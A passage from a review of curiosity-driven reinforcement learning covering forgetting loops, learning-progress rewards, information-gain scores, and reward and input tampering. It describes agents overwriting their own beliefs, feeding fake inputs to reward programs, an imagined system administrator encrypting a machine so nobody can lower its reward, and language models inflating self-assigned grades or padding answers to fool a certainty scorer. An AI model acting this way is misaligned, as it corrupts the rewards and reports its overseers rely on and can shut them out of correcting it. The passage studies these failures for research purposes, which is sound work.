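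A smaller experiment suggested why. An agent wandered at random for a million steps in a grid of 100 squares, each with its own random pattern, and could return to its starting square only when the experimenters reset it. The error on the starting square kept falling when they reset the agent every 200 steps, but rose when they never reset it or left longer and longer gaps between resets. The same thing probably happens in *James Bond*, where a better player survives longer and so trains on more of the other screens before seeing the first one again.

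To see how much harm forgetting does, Hwang and colleagues put an agent with a novelty bonus in a maze of rooms and made its visit counts decay. Without decay, the agent reached an average score of 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse when the counts shrank by 0.05% per iteration, and scored almost nothing when they shrank by 0.1%, a rate that halves a count in about 700 iterations. They reduced forgetting by storing the predictor whenever surprise jumped, starting a new one, and bringing back the old one when the agent returned to similar surroundings. This also improved scores in games with very varied scenes.

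The closest example of the full loop comes from *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) asked an agent to obtain any of 107 items. They chose which item to request next based on learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate.

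With clipped progress, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered a large share of the items. For example, if it improved at finding saplings, the program assigned that task more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items too. Meanwhile it was forgetting how to mine, but the clipped measure didn't count losses, so the program didn't assign mining for practice. After about 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, some success underground counted as progress again, and the agent quickly relearned. Absolute progress prevented these cycles because it also counted losses, which led the program to send the agent back underground.

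The clipped version learned 79 items at its best, compared with 82 for the absolute version and 17 for an agent that received requests at random with no bonus for exploring. Each result comes from a single run because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues call the study partial work and report little variation between runs.

The agent in *Minecraft* wasn't rewarded for progress, since the program used the progress score only to choose requests, but it could still gain from forgetting. It earned a bonus for obtaining any item on which its success rate was below 10%, so it could earn the bonus again for an item once it had largely forgotten how to obtain it. Kanitscheider and colleagues attribute the cycles to how the program chose requests, and they don't suggest that the agent forgot on purpose. Hwang's agents didn't choose to forget either. No experiment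 seems to have tested deliberate forgetting, in which an agent can edit its own memory and earns a reward for relearning.

### The argument for absolute progress

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the absolute change in prediction error, the rule under which the loop earns the most reward. They were replying to a review of curiosity research by Poli and colleagues, which proposed measuring learning progress by the fall in prediction error. On that measure, rising errors count as negative progress and the learner should switch to another task. Chartouny and colleagues think this is often the wrong response. If the task has changed, or the learner has begun to forget it, the learner should return and practise.

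Suppose a robot predicts a toy's position with an error of 5, and then someone swaps the toy's wheels and the error jumps to 40. Under the signed rule, the reward is −35, so the robot avoids the toy even though it now has something new to learn about it. Under the absolute rule, the reward is +35, so the robot investigates. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) uses the absolute rule in an algorithm for a simulated robot with many goals. It reports that this led the robot back to goals it was forgetting and helped it cope with changes to its own body.

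Chartouny and colleagues also think the absolute rule describes people better. In one experiment they cite, people made exploratory choices 5% of the time in a stable task. This rose to 40% three or four trials after the task changed, then slowly returned to 5%. In another experiment, infants explored objects more, and learned more about them, after the objects had behaved surprisingly. Both results fit absolute progress and a plain attraction to surprise equally well. A third study compared the two rules directly, using an arithmetic task. Absolute progress explained people's behaviour and changes in their pupil size significantly better than signed progress did. Chartouny and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether this holds more generally.

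They also point out that learning progress has no standard formula. Researchers have used the fall in prediction error, the absolute change in the percentage of correct answers, the absolute change in competence, and changes in the precision of an internal model. The choice matters because of the forgetting loop. Under the absolute rule, the robot could swap the toy's wheels itself, earn 35 for becoming confused and another 35 for learning the new arrangement, and then swap them back.

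The argument and the loop are compatible if the progress score only directs the agent's attention, as it does in *MAGELLAN*, *CURIOUS* and the *Minecraft* study. A student who notices that her French is slipping should practise it, but she should not be rewarded for letting it slip. An agent that planned ahead to collect as much of the score as possible would have a reason to let its own skills slip.

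### Paying only for a new record

A designer could also reward the agent only when it beats its own best performance. In the loop, the agent would earn 1 the first time it learned the bit and nothing after that, because relearning it would only match its previous best. It would also lose no reward by forgetting, so an agent that forgot by accident would have no reason to avoid the subject.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that if a potential of this kind can never fall and has an upper limit, the reward from it eventually becomes too small to matter. From some point in training onwards, any policy that is best for the combined reward is almost as good at the real task as the best possible policy. In the proof, the curiosity rewards from one attempt at the task telescope, leaving the potential at the end as the only term that depends on the agent's choices. Because the potential only rises towards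 a limit, it must eventually stop rising by much.

They tested this in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must first roll up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the flag or runs out of time. Lidayan and colleagues compared several extra rewards over ten runs each:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | The car went further at first, but later avoided the flag so that it could keep collecting |
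| Change in that distance | The car didn't avoid the flag, but learned no faster |
| Increase in the greatest distance so far, smoothed | The car learned to reach the flag sooner |

The second reward probably failed because it penalised the car for rolling back, which the car has to do to gain speed. Learners sometimes have to get worse before they get better, and a signed reward for knowledge could discourage them in the same way.

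Lidayan and colleagues suggest basing the curiosity reward on the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. A noisy television would soon stop being rewarding, because watching it can't keep improving the model's accuracy. But the agent would also have no reason to relearn what it has forgotten or to adapt after the world changes, which are the cases that concern Chartouny and colleagues. Lidayan and colleagues propose replacing the test cases regularly, though never in the middle of an attempt.

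### Three bits in stages against four at once

A reward for changes of belief can misdirect even an honest agent that never forgets. Viteri and colleagues show this with exact calculations for agents that find the best possible policy, so poor learning can't be the cause.

They first define when one policy explores better than another. Suppose someone has the records collected under policy A but doesn't know which world they came from. If she could use them to fake the records policy B would have produced, as accurately as she likes and whatever the world is, then A explores at least as well as B. She may collect for longer under A than under B. If B's records can't be used to fake A's in the same way, A explores strictly better.

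Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display keeps flashing digits and colours, partly at random, by a rule the agent already knows. The agent will hear the alarm in either mode if it rings.

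Inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing. The inspector's records are enough to simulate the flashing display, since its rule is known, but a player's records are not enough to reliably work out the inspector's answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. An agent rewarded for surprise nevertheless always chooses to play, and so does one with a count-based novelty bonus if it plans for 64 steps or more. Both earn more reward from the display, although they learn nothing from it.

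Viteri and colleagues then compare four rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. The first is information gain. The second, the Brier score, is the sum of the squared changes in each world's probability. The third, the Hellinger score, is the same sum calculated with the square roots of the probabilities. The fourth, the absolute score, is the sum of the sizes of the changes in probability. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed the last two for knowledge-seeking agents in 2013.

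With any discounting, all four rewards lead the agent to inspect. Without it, the Hellinger and absolute scores still do, but information gain and the Brier score no longer distinguish between the modes. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty, with half of its belief on "never" and the rest spread over the possible delays, and it earns two bits on average in either mode. This is a drawback of telescoping. A player that has heard nothing at ten chances for the alarm to ring puts the probability of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, so its average uncertainty is approaching zero. But if the alarm is due at the thousandth chance, the player will be confidently wrong for a long time, and the total reward does not reflect this.

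They do worse in a second example, with sixteen equally likely worlds that differ in four hidden bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and leaves the fourth hidden forever. These are the totals without discounting:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
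| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

Under the absolute score, a bit that rules out half of the remaining worlds earns 1, because those worlds lose a total probability of ½ and the others gain ½. Three such bits earn 3. Revealing everything at once earns 15/8, or 1.875, because fifteen worlds lose 1/16 each and the true one gains 15/16. A single update can never earn more than 2, so one big discovery earns less than several small ones.

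The Hellinger score has the same ceiling and weakness. With any discount factor of 0.9 or above, the best policy under both scores is to take the three bits. Information gain and the Brier score telescope on average, so the agent earns more by ending with more knowledge. Orseau and colleagues' guarantees for their agents still hold, because the guarantees concern what an agent can learn from its current position, and after the agent has chosen the stages, nothing it does can reveal the fourth bit.

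Viteri and colleagues prove a general version of the favorable result. Their agent is rewarded for its total rise in certainty, under any smooth measure of certainty that an informative observation always raises on average. If there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent starts by giving every world nonzero probability, then a policy that explores strictly better always earns strictly more. If some policy explores at least as well as every other, only such policies earn the maximum.

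The theorem has several limits. It doesn't cover the alarm example, because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays, although Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite sets of worlds. It concerns the undiscounted total, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn anything by a particular time. It also can't expand the agent's options. If the agent can look at only one of two hidden bits, no policy explores better than any other, and the theorem doesn't determine which bit to choose. Finally, it doesn't cover agents that are still learning to maximise the reward.

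The theorem also assumes that the agent derives its beliefs from its complete history by Bayes' rule. The Brier score is never negative, so it would not penalize an agent for erasing its memory. In the loop with the switch, the agent would earn 0.5 for each of the ten discoveries and nine erasures, a total of 9.5, compared with 0.5 for an agent that looked once and remembered.

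## Whether the agent can reach the thing that measures its knowledge

A curiosity reward that telescopes subtracts as much when the agent loses knowledge as it adds when the agent gains it, so the agent can't gain reward overall by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. It can still cheat if it can alter the measurement of its knowledge. Suppose the reward program calculates the agent's uncertainty about a switch from a list of probabilities in the agent's memory. An agent that can write to that memory can replace "50% up, 50% down" with "100% up" and earn one bit of reward without looking at the switch. This works even though the reward formula is sound, because the formula uses the false probability.

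The theorems in favour of information gain assume that the agent updates its beliefs honestly. Whether a real agent does so depends on how its designer has connected the agent, its beliefs and the program that computes the reward.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

Engineers often model an agent that can't see its whole situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in a hidden state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. The agent then receives an observation o that depends on the new state and the action. Its belief b assigns a probability to every state, and it revises this belief after each step:

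new b(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over s works out where the world has probably moved, and the factor before it favours states that make the observation likely.

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the state and the action. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) showed that this rules out some goals that concern knowledge, such as finding a hidden object. If the object is in one of four rooms and the agent has found three of them empty, it knows where the object is without having seen it. If the agent had walked through those three rooms without looking, it wouldn't know, but it and the object would be in the same places, so a reward based on the state of the world would be the same.

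If a reward depends only on which of two states the world is in, it can't give the agent 1 for being sure of either state and 0 for having no idea. The agent's expected reward is the average of the two states' rewards, weighted by its belief, so it is a linear function of that belief. At even odds it must lie halfway between the rewards at the two certainties, so if both of those are 1, it is also 1.

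Araya-López and colleagues therefore let the reward be any function of the belief and the action, written ρ(b, a), and call the result a ρPOMDP. Their main example is the negative entropy, shifted so that complete ignorance earns nothing. For n possible states,

ρ(b) = log₂ n + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

With four equally likely rooms, the agent earns 0 per step before it has searched any of them, 0.42 after finding one empty, 1 after two, and 2 after three. It keeps earning 2 per step for as long as it stays certain, so it could earn reward indefinitely from one false entry in its memory.

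Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards towards the certainties, the value of the best plan is convex too. Standard planning programs rely on this property, so they need only small changes to handle rewards for knowledge. Convexity also means that an honest observation never lowers the expected reward.

Araya-López and colleagues argue that a well-posed problem can need a reward for information, even if information is always a means to something else, because designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use. A robot might survey an area, for example, before anyone knows what to do about what it might find. The designer must choose ρ, and *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) calls that choice heuristic and specific to the environment. The framework doesn't require ρ to favour knowledge. In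 *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026), one example of ρ is the distance between the belief and even odds, and reversing its sign rewards the agent for staying ignorant.

A ρPOMDP already allows for some interference with the senses, because the probability of an observation depends on the action. An agent that covers its camera knows that the picture will be black whatever is in the room, so seeing a black picture leaves its belief unchanged. But no action in the model edits b directly, and the agent can't change the update formula, which is part of the mathematics.

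### Tampering with the program or with its input

On a real computer, the agent's belief and the program that computes its reward are both part of the world, so the agent might tamper with them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that turns information into a reward. In input tampering, the agent feeds false information to the unchanged program.

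*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an imaginary case of tampering near the end of this process. An automated system administrator notices that a variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower it. Input tampering is closer to a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The delusion box is the extreme case of input tampering. If the reward is for knowledge, the agent's belief is one of the program's inputs, so overwriting the belief is also input tampering.

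Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view on each visit, like a picture taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

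They draw this situation as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first may affect the second. Arrows run from the agent's action to the state of the world, which includes the positions of the diamonds, and to the observation function, which is how the camera turns the world into a picture. Arrows also run from the state and the observation function to the observation, and from the observation to the reward. The action can therefore affect the reward through the diamonds or through the camera, and the designer wants it to do so only through the diamonds.

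An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. If no chain of arrows in the diagram leads from the agent's action through the camera to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to interfere with the camera. If there is such a chain, the agent may have that goal, but the diagram alone can't establish that it does, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

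The agent in the grid has some reason to leave its camera alone, because it also needs the picture to find its way. Ring and Orseau made this point about their goal-seeker. That reason disappears if the reward program has a separate camera, because the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear. An independent sensor could therefore make tampering more attractive.

One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, the program could give a reward only if the agent moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops, which is the best honest way to deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues note that such a reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but that a designer who knew the policy would find it easier to program the policy directly.

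The idea is more practical for curiosity, because a program can use a record of the agent's observations to work out what an honest learner would now believe. If the agent overwrites its belief about the switch, the record still shows that it never looked. This is a good reason to keep the raw history, which Schmidhuber recommended. But the program would have to repeat much of the agent's learning, and the record must be stored where the agent can't edit it.

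### When an agent would corrupt its own beliefs

The other remedy, from Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In the grid world, a fifth fake picture makes all of them fall off, and the agent then sees the real squares again. To predict what it will see, the agent therefore has to remember where the real diamonds are. A reward program that can read this part of the agent's beliefs can count the real diamonds.

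The weak point is then the predictive model that produces the belief. Suppose one model stores 90% confidence that a diamond is on the left as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Ordinary training could cause such a switch by accident, and an agent that understood the code could cause it on purpose.

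Whether the agent has a reason to do so depends on which model it uses to judge its plans. For example, an agent might give even odds to the two positions of a switch, earn one bit for certainty, and lose 0.2 for the effort of looking.

| Plan | Judged by what its memory will contain | Judged by what its present method would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the switch | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Write "100% up" into memory | 1.0 | 0 |
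| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent overwrites its memory under the middle column. Under the last column, it predicts the observations each plan would bring and calculates how certain its current way of updating would make it after them. Overwriting brings no observations, so it earns nothing. Schmidhuber used the same method in 2007 to protect the reward function of his Gödel machine, which evaluates possible futures by its current reward function and not by any replacement.

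Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that judge plans by their present model. The first kind foresees that its later self will act on the model it has then, so it may want to stop anyone from changing the model. That would protect a curious agent from self-inflicted errors, but could also lead it to resist ordinary training. The second kind plans as if its present model will choose all its future actions, so it has no reason to protect the model or damage it. This result holds only if the reward program is fixed, the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Without the last condition, the agent could seek out beliefs that the program misinterprets.

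Everitt and colleagues leave goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work, so applying their results to curiosity takes an extra step. That step is simple for information gain, because an agent can change its beliefs about the switch without changing how it updates them. It is harder for learning progress, which rewards changes to the model itself. If the agent judged plans by a frozen copy of its present model, it would expect no progress from any of them. The designer would instead have to hold the learning procedure fixed, so that the agent estimates how much this procedure would learn from each plan. Even then, the agent would still be drawn to the encrypting device, because it would genuinely learn from real observations there.

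The remedy also requires an agent that can imagine a future first and then evaluate it. Everitt and Hutter observe that many agents do not separate these steps, because they learn directly which actions tend to bring reward. Reward training of language models usually works this way. The model produces an answer, a program computes a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. If a false measurement brings more reward, training reinforces whatever produced it, whether or not the model has any notion of cheating.

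### A model that grades its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this in its simplest form by letting a model set its own reward.

They first state when manipulation is sure to win. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always take an action that brings the full reward of 1, and no honest action brings more than some lower amount r on average. Manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

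1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is positive for every discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the totals are 10 and 9.8. Patience doesn't help, because the agent can resume manipulating after any honest step. An agent that grades itself meets these conditions easily, since it can always award itself a 1, while an honest grader must sometimes admit to imperfect work. The lemma is close to a restatement of its assumptions. The experiment asks whether ordinary training actually finds the exploit.

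Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. An automatic score called ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary, served as the true quality of the summaries. Each model trained under three conditions:

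- In the control condition, the reward was the true score and the model gave no grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the self-graded condition, the model's grade was the reward.

On the summaries, self-grading raised Llama's reward to about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

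Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. Under self-grading, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest condition, where the grade had no effect on the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries but close to zero or negative for the other two tasks. The model was therefore already overrating its summaries, and control over the reward added about 0.37 to that inflation.

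Part of the 0.55 may come from how ROUGE scores summaries rather than from overconfidence, since a good summary in different words gets a low score. A model that grades its summary 0.7 for quality may be right even if the overlap is only 0.2. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable than either figure alone because the models graded themselves in the same way in both.

Mistral inflated its own grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and inflated grades as separate sources of reward. They also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers release it. Their experiment doesn't test this, and it covers only two small models with a very obvious way to cheat.

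### Certainty as a reward

A subtler approach leaves out the explicit grade and rewards a model for how confidently it writes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call this measure self-certainty. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty is the average distance of these probabilities from an even spread:

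self-certainty = average over the text of KL(even spread ‖ model's probabilities)

With a vocabulary of four words, self-certainty is 0 when the model gives every word the same probability. It is 0.62 bits when the model gives one word 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.99 bits when it gives one word 97% and the others 1% each. The formula doesn't use the correct answer. Unlike information gain, self-certainty rewards low uncertainty however the model reached it.

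Zhao and colleagues had models attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems seven times, and reinforced the attempts with above-average self-certainty. They compared this with rewarding correct answers and with rewarding agreement, where an attempt earns a reward if its answer is the most common among the seven. The table shows the percentage correct for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. All the training was on mathematics, so the last two columns test skills the training did not cover.

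| Reward used in training | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Agreement | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding certainty or agreement worked nearly as well on mathematics as rewarding correct answers, and rewarding certainty worked best on code. Some of the gain probably comes from better presentation. A smaller version of the model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, which it can't have learned from scratch in so little training. Before training, it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, and it no longer did so afterward.

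Rewarding a model for certainty can raise its accuracy without teaching it any new facts. The reward reinforces the answers the model already gives most often, which helps when most of those answers are correct. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 30, so it averages 51%. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer to each question, it will score 70%, but it will get the other 30 questions wrong every time.

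Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding another, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This text was easy for the frozen copy to predict, so measured certainty rose while accuracy collapsed. The model could not alter the scorer, but it wrote all of the scorer's input, so this was input tampering. When the scorer changed along with the model, this behavior did not appear and training stayed stable. Correct answers also kept higher certainty scores than incorrect ones, which is evidence against a general collapse into wrong answers given with high certainty.

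Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *No Free Lunch*. They trained several models on the same problems with self-certainty and two closely related rewards, and proved under simplifying assumptions that all three make a model's choices less varied. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, eventually below its level before training. In some runs training broke down and the answers suddenly became very short. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little, probably because their choices were less varied to begin with. One model specialised in mathematics was an exception and kept improving.

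Zhang and colleagues link the decline to words such as "but" and "wait", which became rarer during training. These words often appear where a model is unsure how to continue, so a reward for certainty discourages them. They also tend to appear where the model reconsiders a mistake, so it can become more certain by checking its work less.

The two studies used the same training problems and shared one model, Qwen2.5-3B, so differences in the training setup probably matter. But the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, the certainty-trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on school mathematics and 61.8% on competition mathematics after ten updates, but 79.2% and 61.2% in the main results. The version trained on correct answers rose from 75.8% to 82.6% on school mathematics and from 59.6% to 63.6% on competition mathematics. The certainty-trained model's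 declines are small enough to be chance, but they fit an early gain followed by a slow loss.

### Information gain checked against a known answer

A model that searches for documents before it answers can earn a reward closer to true information gain, because each document may change the model's beliefs. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures this change by having the model answer a question several times with a retrieved document and several times without it. A separate program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the share of probability in each group serves as the model's belief.

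Hu and colleagues reward the change in the log probability of the correct answer. The more obvious reward is the fall in the entropy of the model's belief. They prove that this reward telescopes, but they don't use it for training because a document that makes the model confidently wrong can lower the entropy as much as one that makes it confidently right.

One of their test questions is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed, and the correct answer is Bolton. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model starts by giving Bolton and Manchester a 50% chance each.

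| Belief after reading the document | Fall in entropy, in bits | Rise in log₂ probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% Bolton | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 95% Manchester | 0.71 | −3.32 |

The middle column shows the model's own scores, which don't distinguish the helpful document from the misleading one. The last column shows scores based on a known answer, where a misleading document lowers the score by far more than a helpful one raises it.

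Hu and colleagues add this reward to an ordinary reward for a correct final answer. On seven sets of questions, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 29.9% without the information reward and 34.6% with it at the best weight. All five weights they tried improved on leaving the reward out, but the scores varied irregularly between 30.4% and 34.6%, so some of the best weight's advantage may be luck. The comparison shows that a checked information reward helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the checking, because neither condition used the fall in entropy.

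Although the correct answer is known, the model being trained can still affect part of the measurement, because it supplies the probability from which the gain starts. A model that answered worse without documents would appear to learn more from them. The training method happens to remove most of this incentive. It compares several attempts at the same question, and a poor starting point raises the reward for all of them equally, so no attempt gains an advantage. An agent would still have a reason to start badly if it planned across the whole of training and were rewarded for its total gain instead of how each attempt compared with the others.

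Designers also can't check an agent against known answers when it investigates an open question. They must either trust the agent's own estimate of what it has learned or wait for an outcome that the agent can predict but can't influence.

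## What trained agents do when curiosity reward is cheap to obtain

Most of the arguments so far concern the policy that would earn the most reward. A trained agent may behave differently, because its learning algorithm may never find that policy. The difference is easiest to study when the agent can earn curiosity reward with little effort, by pressing a button once or standing in the right room.

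### The best policy and the learned policy

Several of the experiments below use the algorithm proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The agent acts partly at random, and PPO compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the agent expected. It then makes the actions that did better than expected slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely, without searching through all possible policies for the best one.

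Suppose an agent has four buttons. One gives a reward of 1 per press, while a particular sequence of ten presses gives a reward of 1,000. The best policy is to keep entering the sequence. But an agent that presses at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of entering it on any attempt, and it will almost immediately find the button that gives 1. Training then makes pressing that button a habit, which makes the agent even less likely to find the sequence.

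The gap between a learner and the best policy can also help the learner. Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing surprise would never inspect the machine with the alarm. They add that this result is about the evidence the best policy collects, and that a learner may have collected more before reaching that policy. If the machine stayed the same between attempts, an agent that tried both modes early in training would have the inspection results in its data even if it later settled on play.

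In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever thinking led to reward, and that the trained agent need not want reward at all. A child who gets sweets for reading may grow up to love books more than sweets. On this view, if an agent has never tampered with its reward, training has not reinforced tampering, and even an agent that later works out that tampering would bring more reward has no motive to do it unless training has made it care about reward.

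This weakens the prediction that a curious agent would build Yudkowsky's encrypting device. An agent trained on toys and mazes might learn to look closely at unfamiliar things, which wouldn't necessarily lead it to build such a device.

The usual reply is that training also reinforces tampering if the agent ever happens to try it, as happened with Africa and Ting's self-graded models. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites two more findings in support. Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes later tampered with their own reward, and Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more.

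Some agents also use predictions of reward more directly. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in agents that learn a model of their environment and then practise inside it. The program computes intrinsic rewards for imagined sequences of events, and the exploring policy learns from them. Turner's point still applies to how the policy learns, but such an agent could come to favor an exploit after imagining it many times, even if it had rarely encountered it in reality.

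Whether an agent exploits the reward therefore depends largely on how easily it can find the exploit. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions, one of which presses a reset button, will press it on one step in seven and is bound to discover what it does, but it would almost never build a cipher machine by accident.

### A television with a channel button

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. One version still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest this happened because game designers tend to put new things along the path to a higher score. Losing also sends the player back to a familiar opening screen, so the agents learned to stay alive.

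None of the agents seemed to get trapped by noise in the games. But in a version of *Pong* where curious agents controlled both paddles, they created a source of noise, apparently by accident. Their rallies became so long that the emulator stopped responding and began cycling randomly through background colors.

Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-TV problem in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the last room. An agent trained with only this reward never found the goal, but one that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

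They measured prediction error in two ways. One used image features from a network with fixed random weights. The other used features that help identify the agent's last action, which should filter out events the agent can't influence. The television slowed both versions. The filter probably helped little here because the agent's own action changed the channel.

An agent that maximized prediction error alone would have no reason to leave the television, but these agents also had a reward for reaching the goal. The experiment shows that noise within easy reach can badly distract a learner. Burda and colleagues did not calculate which mixture of watching and walking would have earned the most reward, so it is unclear whether the agents that got away earned more or less than they would have by staying.

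*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how long two agents linger near noise they don't control. The agents explored a maze of four rooms, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other two rooms, the agent's observation included an extra number that changed randomly at every step. One agent received a reward for reaching the goal and a novelty reward from random network distillation, the method that forgot the opening screen of *James Bond*. The other had no novelty reward. It learned which situations resembled the goal, moved towards them, and gradually ruled out those where it had not found the goal.

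The novelty-driven agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, and this continued after it had discovered the goal. But noise lowered its success rate only a little more than the goal-directed agent's. The novelty-driven agent's rate fell by about 11% from 90%, and the goal-directed agent's fell by about 8% from 98%.

Bastankhah and colleagues also replaced the noise with an extra dimension in which the agent could move freely. The start and the goal were both at zero in that dimension, so the agent didn't need to explore it. The novelty-driven agent visited 65% of the enlarged maze, and the goal-directed agent visited 40%. This is a very mild form of staging one's own discoveries, since the agent could always reach somewhere new by moving in a direction irrelevant to the task. However, the novelty reward may not explain the whole difference, because the two agents learn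 in very different ways.

Prediction error can still work very well as a reward on standard benchmarks, which aren't designed to trap curious agents. Keller and colleagues found it among the best of 24 rewards in Craftax, a game similar to *Minecraft*, and found that curiosity rewards were the strongest group overall. They judged each reward by how useful the resulting model was for later tasks, not by how much reward the agent collected.

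Without a safeguard, training itself might also damage an agent's world model, even if the agent never took an action to do so. Training adjusts a network in whatever direction improves its score. If it could adjust the world model to raise the curiosity reward, it might make the model worse at predicting, because experience is more surprising to a bad model. Keller and colleagues blocked those adjustments, so the curiosity reward could change the model only by changing what experience the agent collected.

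### Rewarding improvement when noise is one action away

Rewarding learning progress should make the television boring. *Learning Progress Monitoring*, a method from Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, applies this idea to agents that see camera images. The agent has two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other estimates how wrong the previous version of the first network would have been. After each observation,

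reward = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

Suppose the previous version of the agent's prediction model had an error of 40 in some corridor and the current version has an error of 20. The agent earns ln(40/20), or about 0.69. In front of random pictures, both versions have an average error of 50. The current version might have an error of 45 on one picture, so the agent gains 0.11, and an error of 55 on the next, so it loses 0.10. These small gains and losses roughly cancel, so the agent has no lasting reason to stay.

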